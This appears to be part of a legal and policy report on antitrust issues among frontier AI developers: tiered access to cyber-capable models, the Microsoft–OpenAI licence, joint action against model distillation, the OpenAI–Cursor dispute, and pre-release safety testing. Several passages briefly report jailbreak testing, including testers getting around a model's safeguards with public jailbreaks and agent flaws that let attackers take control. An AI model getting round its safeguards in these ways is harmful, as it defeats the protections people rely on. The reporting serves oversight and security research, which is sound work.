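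On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to give the advanced functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders. Forlini reports that the group included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme, but that OpenAI would not name them.

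The main difference from Glasswing is that OpenAI began offering Astra to ordinary customers two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. In tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, but it had already moved to public release with safeguards for Fable 5.

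By late November, the two companies had the following tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Strongest models with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, checking flaws | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Mythos 5.2 |
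| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding and repairing flaws | GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

OpenAI had not yet extended Astra's advanced functions to Daybreak Blue, although it had planned to. In a test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent with access at the Blue tier, while a specialised model available through the Red tier completed 95 per cent.

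OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is vague enough to favour large companies, much like Anthropic's early focus on attacks that could affect 100 million people. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from passing their access on to customers and runs a separate partner programme for security companies that want to build products.

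### Agreement or the same reasoning?

Two rivals that both restrict their best cybersecurity tools may have agreed to do so, or each may have recognised the same danger. Under *Twombly*, similar conduct alone is not enough to prove an agreement. Each company had its own reasons to be careful, since an attack carried out with its model could bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

Each company could also make money from selective access. OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, and Axios describes the approach as giving both companies "the best of both worlds". The restrictions are therefore weak evidence of an agreement, because each company could have a commercial reason to adopt them without a promise from the other.

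The differences in timing and terms also suggest independent decisions. OpenAI started first, and it put Astra on general sale instead of withholding the whole model, as Anthropic had done in April. The fall in the price of Mythos is consistent with competition, although lower running costs could also explain it.

Anthropic and OpenAI share some customers. Cisco and Cloudflare use Mythos Preview and also take part in OpenAI's partner programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Customers often buy from competing suppliers, which is lawful. It would become a problem if the suppliers used a shared customer to pass their plans to each other and agree on whom to exclude.

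A common list of customers to refuse, or an agreed date for lifting restrictions, would be stronger evidence. OpenAI has said it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. As with any common test, the antitrust risk would rise if a bad rating required both companies to withhold a model or turn away the same kinds of customers.

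## The licence between Microsoft and OpenAI

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI covers who may sell OpenAI's models, whose computers they run on and, for a time, whether Microsoft could build its own most advanced AI. Most developers decide these matters alone. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, rents computing power to it, licenses its models and competes with it through an assistant called Copilot. The companies have published only summaries of the contract, so outsiders know some terms only from press reports and court filings.

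### How the terms changed

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Much of the money came as Azure credits, according to press reports quoted in Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed for the ChatGPT subscribers in *Bryant v. Microsoft*. Microsoft described itself as the "preferred partner" for selling OpenAI's technology, but the subscribers say it had exclusive rights. By the end of 2024 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and was reportedly entitled to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue.

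In January 2025, the companies loosened the cloud terms so that OpenAI could get new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft then announced two larger revisions, in October 2025 and April 2026 (Microsoft, 2025, 2026). In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
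| **Microsoft's licence** | Exclusive until AGI | Exclusive until AGI, and lasting to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| **Who decides that AGI has arrived** | OpenAI | OpenAI, but an expert panel must verify it | Licence and payments no longer depend on AGI |
| **Microsoft's own work on AGI** | Reportedly barred | Allowed, with compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's technology | No change announced |
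| **Access to OpenAI's models through other clouds** | Azure only | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| **OpenAI's payments to Microsoft** | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, with a cap |

The October terms also let OpenAI release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria, which the companies did not publish. Microsoft had a commercial interest in those criteria, because an exclusive licence is worth much less if anyone can download a similar model for free.

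Before the April revision, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

### The AGI clause

The AGI clause gave OpenAI a way out of its obligations. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had a strong reason to do so, because each year it brought the declaration forward would save it Microsoft's 20 per cent share of revenue, which would be $4 billion on annual revenue of $20 billion.

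The contract may have limited this power. The subscribers' complaint quotes a report by The Information that the 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems that can generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That definition is a poor guide to danger, because a model that could break into most computer networks might not meet it, even though a very popular chatbot could.

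The expert panel took the final decision away from the company that would gain from it. But the October announcement did not define AGI or specify who would choose the experts. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI would pay Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Willison (2026) takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and The Decoder also reports that it has.

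Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake, tried a capability trigger and then replaced it with dates. Dates work well for dividing revenue, but an agreement meant to prevent accidents can't rely on them as easily.

### What OpenAI licenses

The October terms divide OpenAI's technology into two groups. The first includes model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft has rights to these until 2032. The second group, "research", consists of models intended only for internal use and the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models. Microsoft's rights to research were to end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft did not say in April whether that had changed.

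These rights differ from an ordinary patent licence. A patent is public, so the licensee mainly needs permission to use what it describes. Weights and research methods are valuable because they are secret, and Microsoft cannot use them until OpenAI hands them over. Trade secret law protects them only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Copyright covers code that people write, but it is uncertain whether it covers weights, because a computer produces them.

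Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is now non-exclusive, so Microsoft can still use the models but can no longer stop Amazon from offering them. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* notes that exclusivity had limited other cloud providers' ability to sell OpenAI's models directly. Amazon still has to negotiate its own terms, which may let it run a model for customers but not study or modify it. Azure also gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. The announcement gives no length for this head start.

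The end of the licence will be harder to manage, because Microsoft can delete the weights in 2032 but its engineers will still know the methods they have learned. A contract therefore needs separate rules for models that the licensee has built with the owner's help.

A licence also complicates any promise to delay a release. A developer that has licensed its new model to a cloud company might agree with another developer to wait until June. The cloud company could still start selling the model in April, unless the licence lets the model's developer set the date. Similarly, the published terms do not settle whether Microsoft could have sold GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI decided to shelve it.

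### Restraints that serve a joint project

A baker who sells her shop may promise the buyer not to open another one nearby for two years. The promise restricts competition, but without it she could win back her customers the next day, and nobody would pay much for the shop. William Howard Taft, then a federal judge, discussed such sales in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898). He reasoned that a restraint can be lawful if it is ancillary, meaning that it supports a lawful main transaction and goes no further than necessary. The pipe makers in the case lost because they had no such transaction and had only agreed which of them would win each contract.

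Modern courts apply the rule of reason to a restraint that a genuine joint project reasonably requires. Defendants can still lose if the restraint does more harm than good.

*Polk Bros v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985) concerned a store near Chicago that Polk Bros, an appliance seller, and Forest City, a building materials seller, had built together. Each promised not to sell the other's main products there, but Forest City later wanted to sell appliances. A federal appeals court refused to condemn the promise under the per se rule because the companies might never have built the store without it. The court judged the promise by the circumstances in which the companies had made it.

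The Ninth Circuit applied the doctrine in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021). AMN supplied hospitals with travelling nurses and used a competitor, Aya, to fill some posts. Aya had promised not to recruit AMN's employees, and the court accepted that AMN needed this protection to work with a rival.

EU law has a stricter test. In *MasterCard v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the main project must be impossible without the restriction, not just harder or less profitable. But a restriction that passes the test falls outside the prohibition in Article 101, so the companies don't have to meet the four conditions of the exception.

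### The reported bar and the compute thresholds

Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". Press reports said the contract had previously barred Microsoft from doing so, and the word "now" is consistent with that, but neither company has published the clause.

Microsoft and OpenAI clearly had a joint project, in which Microsoft supplied money and computers and OpenAI supplied models. Some protection for OpenAI's secrets was probably necessary. Suppose Alder would earn $4 billion from sharing its methods with Birch, but would lose $6 billion if Birch used them to build a better model. Alder will refuse to share. If Birch promises not to use the methods this way, the project can go ahead.

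The reported bar seems to have gone further, because it would also have covered AGI that Microsoft built with its own methods. OpenAI could argue that only a complete ban would protect it, since it had no practical way to tell whose ideas Microsoft's engineers were using. A plaintiff could answer that the companies dropped the bar in 2025 and kept working together. That answer has limited force under the approach in *Polk Bros*, because OpenAI may have needed more protection when it was a small laboratory dependent on one very large company.

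Even if the bar was ancillary, a court would have to consider its effect on competition. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, a little over seven months after the bar ended, Microsoft was promoting its own frontier models as a way to depend less on OpenAI. This suggests that the bar may have kept a capable competitor out of the market, although Microsoft may also have needed the years under the bar to learn how to build such models.

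The compute thresholds are easier to defend. They apply only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared it, so Microsoft can avoid them by relying on its own technology. Microsoft described the thresholds as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time. If they are upper limits, as the wording suggests, their effect depends on how fast training runs grow. For example, if the limit were ten times the size of Microsoft's largest run and its runs quadrupled in size each year, they would reach 4 times the original size after one year and 16 times after two, so the limit would start to constrain Microsoft during the second year.

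This is the closest public example to the pace clause between Alder and Birch, because two developers agreed to limit how much computing one of them could use. But the limit applies only to Microsoft, and it appears intended to protect OpenAI's technology from a partner. Microsoft did not present it as a safety measure.

### The subscribers' suit

The subscribers filed *Bryant* on 13 October 2025, two weeks before the companies announced the first large revision. They mainly challenged the exclusive cloud clause. They argue that Microsoft and OpenAI are horizontal competitors, and that Microsoft used its control over OpenAI's computing power to restrict a rival's output. They claim this was unlawful under either the per se rule or the rule of reason.

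The Bathaee Dunne complaint cites the delayed release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as an example. OpenAI first offered the model only to subscribers who paid $200 a month, and Altman blamed a shortage of chips. In June OpenAI arranged to rent computing power from Google and cut its price for software developers by about 80 per cent. The subscribers call this a natural experiment.

The experiment is obviously flawed because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had started a price war a few months earlier. The subscribers were still paying about $20 a month when they sued, as they had in 2023, but they argue that the restriction gave them less for that money.

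Microsoft's incentives are also mixed. If ChatGPT gains $100 in revenue, Microsoft receives $20 under the reported revenue share and may earn more from renting computers to OpenAI. Microsoft would lose overall only if Copilot's profit fell by more than Microsoft gained from ChatGPT. The subscribers argue, however, that Microsoft gave up some long-term profit to stop OpenAI from surpassing Copilot.

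Microsoft argued that the subscribers had bought from OpenAI, not from Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft seeks dismissal of antitrust claims involving OpenAI pricing*. *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (Miller, 2026) reports that at a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative, and Judge P. Casey Pitts questioned its alternative request for arbitration. Law360 reported that Pitts rejected the arbitration request in September but dismissed the antitrust claim.

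If the court dismissed the case because the injury was too indirect, it would not decide whether the cloud clause was lawful. The developers in *Buist* would find it harder to argue that the injury was too indirect, because their customers bought subscriptions from the companies that allegedly agreed to slow down.

### What the competition authorities examined

Several authorities reviewed the partnership, mostly to decide whether Microsoft had in effect taken over OpenAI. Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded in 2023 that it could not review the investment as a merger, largely because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft first invested. The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control, but it asked for more information about the exclusivity clauses.

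Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reached a similar result in March 2025, after more than a year. It found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so the merger rules did not apply. The authority warned that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

In January 2025, US FTC staff published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The study did not decide whether any contract was lawful. None of these reviews approved the reported bar on AGI work, so they offer little protection to developers that want to copy it.

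### A release date without a joint project

If Alder and Birch agree only to hold back their models until June, they have no shared product or investment for the delay to support, so they cannot rely on the ancillary restraints doctrine. Their agreement also differs from a patent licence that starts on a set date. The licence gives a rival permission to use an invention, but Alder and Birch need no permission from each other to release their own models.

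Alder and Birch would also lack two practical advantages that Microsoft and OpenAI had as partners. Microsoft knew roughly how much computing power OpenAI used while it supplied all of it, and each company stood to lose a great deal if the other ended the partnership. Alder and Birch would have to pay for monitoring and find some other penalty for cheating.

Joint safety testing could be a genuine project, but it would justify only the restrictions the testing needs. Suppose Birch's experts spend five weeks examining Alder's unreleased model. Birch could justify promising not to use what they learn to improve its own products, because Alder might otherwise refuse to give them access. Birch would find it much harder to justify promising to keep its own model off the market until June, since its experts could examine Alder's model just as well if Birch's were already on sale.

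## Joint action against model copying, and cutting off customers

A company can also profit from a rival's technology without a licence like Microsoft's, by distilling the rival's model. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In April 2026, the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models.

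### What the developers share

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members, but SpaceXAI is not.

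The six members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, threats such as attackers and their methods, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The examples of information to share include signs of unauthorised access but not distillation.

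The cooperation seems to be narrower than the April headlines suggested. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, who told Congress that members have been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it ...". In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what security information competitors may share, especially about distillation.

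Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, neither approved the joint effort nor warned against it. Asked about it on 16 April, he declined to comment directly and said the division was monitoring the field, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was open to "creative solutions" but intended to crack down on unlawful collaborations. His successor, Stanley Woodward, has since said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports.

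### Which rights protect a model from copying

A developer's most direct protection is its contract with customers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and xAI's terms are similar, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build a commercial competitor.

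But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a software licence against a customer who had copied its telephone listings, even though copyright did not protect them. The court noted that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street. Similarly, if Cedar buys a million of Alder's answers from a data broker, the broker may have broken its contract with Alder, but Cedar never had one.

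Courts may also refuse to enforce a contract used as a substitute for copyright. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, Musk's social network, against Bright Data, a company that had copied public posts. X did not own the copyright in the posts, and the judge thought it was trying to create a private copyright system.

Trade secret law clearly covers the theft of a model's weights. Distillation is a harder case, because the copier sees only answers that the developer sells to the public. Federal law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. A copier that opens accounts under false names has a weaker defence, because the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public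 website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

The *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (1986) forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, but it does little against a paying customer who misuses a model's answers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. The law is more useful after a developer has closed the customer's account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found a violation when a company kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop.

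Copyright is the weakest of these protections. American copyright requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so text that a model writes by itself has no copyright. OpenAI's terms also give customers any rights OpenAI has in the answers. Even a valid copyright would protect only the wording of an answer, and Cedar's model could learn to solve the same equations without repeating any of Alder's sentences.

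A patent would give Alder much more power, because a patent owner can stop anyone from making, using or selling an invention for about 20 years, even someone who invented it independently. Alder might patent a training method, but Cedar could use another one. If Cedar builds an equally good model through its own research, contracts, trade secrets, computer-access law and copyright will not keep that model off the market.

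### Sharing warnings and choosing customers together

Suppose Alder notices 400 new accounts that pay with the same few cards and send thousands of slightly different versions of the same maths problems. Alder gives Birch the accounts' network addresses and hashes of their prompts. The hashes are short codes that let Birch look for identical prompts without reading Alder's. Birch finds 150 similar accounts among its own customers. It closes 120 and keeps the other 30, which belong to a university research group.

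This exchange is probably lawful, because it concerns technical signs of abuse and Birch makes its own decision. *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) supports this view. Builders could reserve cement at a fixed price for a particular job, and when prices rose, some claimed the full amount for one job from several manufacturers. The manufacturers told one another about these contracts and about customers who paid late. The Supreme Court found no violation because there was no proof that the manufacturers had agreed on how to treat the customers.

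Now suppose that Alder and Birch agree to refuse service to Cedar because it is building a competing model. Cedar may not have distilled their models, and may want to use them only to write software. Even if it has distilled them, the two developers have jointly decided who may buy from them, which raises the risk of an unlawful group boycott.

The closest precedent is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). In the 1930s, American dress designers complained that other manufacturers were copying their designs, which had no patent or copyright protection, and selling the copies cheaply. Through the Guild, the designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies. The Guild inspected the shops and fined members who broke the boycott. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the scheme and said the result would be the same even if copying were illegal in every state.

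Developers can argue that a copied model is more dangerous than a copied dress. Meserole explained in testimony that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if the copier publishes it. But the Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to safety arguments for private restraints, and it rejected the engineers' safety defense of their ban on competitive bidding.

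A shared blacklist would fall between these examples. If Alder names Cedar as a suspected copier and sends the evidence, Birch can check it. But if Birch automatically blocks every company on the list, a court could infer an agreement to refuse them all. Even a purely technical list could block an honest customer by mistake, so developers should let customers challenge the evidence.

### OpenAI and Cursor

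OpenAI made a decision of this kind on its own in August 2026. Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, offered models from several developers, including OpenAI. Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply Cursor on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and would not provide new models before then.

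OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It cited a broken contract with Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022, and Musk's testimony earlier in 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Musk had admitted that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

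The effect on Cursor would have been fairly small. Its chief executive said that OpenAI served 5 per cent of Cursor's customers, and Anthropic promised to keep supplying the company. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices.

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access and, on 2 December, announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but the companies have not published these terms. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* adds that the companies have not disclosed the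 price either.

Nobody outside the companies knows why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wants more revenue before it goes public and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to it. If the new protections work, OpenAI has solved its problem with a restriction narrower than a complete refusal. A promise not to train on OpenAI's answers would be easy to defend as part of the supply contract, but a promise not to build better coding models at all would raise the same doubts as the reported bar on Microsoft's AGI work.

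### When one company may refuse a rival

A company that decides on its own to refuse a customer has not made an agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. The relevant rule is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. A plaintiff must usually show that the company has monopoly power or is dangerously close to having it. Even a monopolist is generally free to choose its customers.

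*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985) is the main exception. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket to all four. The larger company then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its lift tickets to Highlands even at full price. Highlands' share of the market fell from 20.5 per cent to 11 per cent in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up sales and annoyed its own customers to weaken a rival, and had no good business reason for doing so.

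The Court kept this exception narrow in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A federal statute required Verizon, the dominant local telephone company in New York, to share its network with rivals. A customer of one rival claimed that Verizon had deliberately given those rivals poor service. The Court rejected the antitrust claim. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its reluctance was not evidence that it was sacrificing profit to hurt rivals. The Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment, require judges to set prices and bring rivals into negotiations that could lead to collusion.

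In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit drew three conditions from these cases. The company must have ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable reason must be to give up profit now to earn more later by excluding a rival, and it must already sell the product to similar customers. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years and sold the same models to others, so a plaintiff could probably meet the first and third conditions. Musk's testimony would make the second very difficult to meet. Cursor would also struggle to show that OpenAI had monopoly power, because Anthropic was still supplying Cursor.

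A plaintiff might answer that OpenAI feared distillation only because it feared competition. Suppose Alder earns $10 million a year by supplying Cedar, but would lose $15 million in sales if Cedar trained a rival model on Alder's answers. Cutting Cedar off saves Alder $5 million, all of it from facing less competition. Even so, a court is unlikely to make Alder help Cedar copy its product in breach of a contract, since *Trinko* gives great weight to the incentive to invest.

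The European Union also sets a strict test for when a dominant company must supply a rival. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice required proof that the service was indispensable, that refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the newspaper, and that the publisher had no objective justification for refusing. The EU's rules on switching cloud providers would not have helped Cursor either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not those a provider drops.

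### When several refuse together

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to stop supplying Cursor, Cursor could have sued under Section 1 without proving that any of the three had a monopoly. It would also have lost far more than the models that served 5 per cent of its customers. OpenAI's experience with Musk's companies was a good reason for OpenAI to refuse on its own, but it would not have justified an agreement with the other two, just as real copying did not justify the dress designers' boycott.

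The best argument for joint action is that a copier needs access to only one capable model. Suppose Alder and Birch finish equally capable models in January. Until July, Alder sells only to customers it has checked, while Birch sells to everyone from the start. Cedar can start distilling Birch's model in January, so Alder has given up six months of sales to other customers and barely delayed Cedar. A joint restriction might work, but Just Security warns that a court could treat it as an output restriction and condemn it under the per se rule.

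The delay could be valuable. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. In July, the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) notes that the administration still supports open-weight models in general.

A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would protect some joint action of this kind. Developers could share information about distillation and delay releases together if they acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed security risk. They would have to prove this in court, and would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers' institute advised the sponsors.

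The bill covers only distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that poses a significant threat to national security. It would probably not protect an agreement to cut off SpaceX for copying.

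## Safety review before release

Two developers that delay their models together need a statute like that bill because they have made an agreement. They don't need one if an outside reviewer sets a release date for each of them. Suppose a reviewer takes 30 days to test each model from two developers, Alder and Birch. Alder submits its model on 1 March, passes, and starts selling it on 31 March. Birch submits its model on 20 March and fails. It spends six weeks on repairs, passes a second review, and starts selling the model on 30 June. Neither company has to know the other's plans, and each release date depends on the condition of that company's model.

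Safety review works only if the reviewer can refuse a release and has enough staff. If the reviewer could test only one model at a time, Birch's first review would start 11 days late because it would have to wait for Alder's to finish. Alder could also delay Birch by submitting models it did not intend to sell soon.

### What the government testers do

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute both test models before release. Both are successors to "safety institutes" that their governments set up in 2023. By November 2026 the American body had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither country requires developers to take part, and a typical review runs like this:

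1. **Agreement.** The developer signs a voluntary agreement with the government. Anthropic and OpenAI signed American ones in 2024, and CAISI announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* counts five developers in all. Meta was not among them.
2. **Access.** The developer provides the model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what it could do for someone who got past them. The American agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given the British institute prototype safeguards and a version of a model that did not refuse requests.
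3. **Testing.** In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development. They also tried to get around its safeguards.
4. **Findings.** The testers report to the developer, which decides what to change and when to release the model.
5. **Publication.** The institutes may publish a summary, without details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

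Neither institute has published a minimum time for testing. In their 2024 joint reports, the institutes warned that their testing time was limited and that they might have found more with longer. The developer largely controls the time available because it chooses when to hand over the model and when to release it.

Neither institute can delay a model's release. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got around its safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model anyway, and the institutes published their report the following month. The release was defensible, since other models had the same weakness.

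Voluntary testing can still make a product safer. In 2025, American testers found two flaws in a released OpenAI agent that, combined with another technique, let an attacker take control of it about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The number of pre-release reviews is unclear. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The newsletter aicentral describes many of them as pre-release, but CAISI said only that they included some models that were still unreleased, and its agreements also cover post-release tests and other research. The British institute said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in two years, without separating tests done before release from those done after.

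American testing has since become less visible. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISSI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Such a small body would struggle to review every frontier model promptly, even if Congress gave it the power to block them.

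### Evaluators inside the company

A government tester usually sees a nearly finished model for a short time. An embedded evaluator can also watch how the company trains the model and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first arrangement began in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had started receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

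Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove passages in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what was removed. This right matters because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes three tiers of access for independent evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish freely, apart from redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, and only METR is in it. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

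OpenAI was slower, saying in October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. By December, Mowshowitz had concluded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that the developers had not delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

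Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside large banks. The comparison works for access, because a bank, like an AI developer, knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. But American bank supervisors have a legal right to enter, and they can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

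METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR is better placed to warn the public than bank supervisors, who usually keep their findings confidential, but it cannot make Anthropic withdraw a model.

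Paying for reviews is a further difficulty. METR takes no money from the large developers, although it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, but thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. Banks also pay fees to some of their supervisors, but this causes less trouble because a bank cannot replace a supervisor whose findings it dislikes.

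Even regulators with legal authority may fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023. An evaluator with the power to stop a release would also need clear instructions on when to use that power.

### The White House accord

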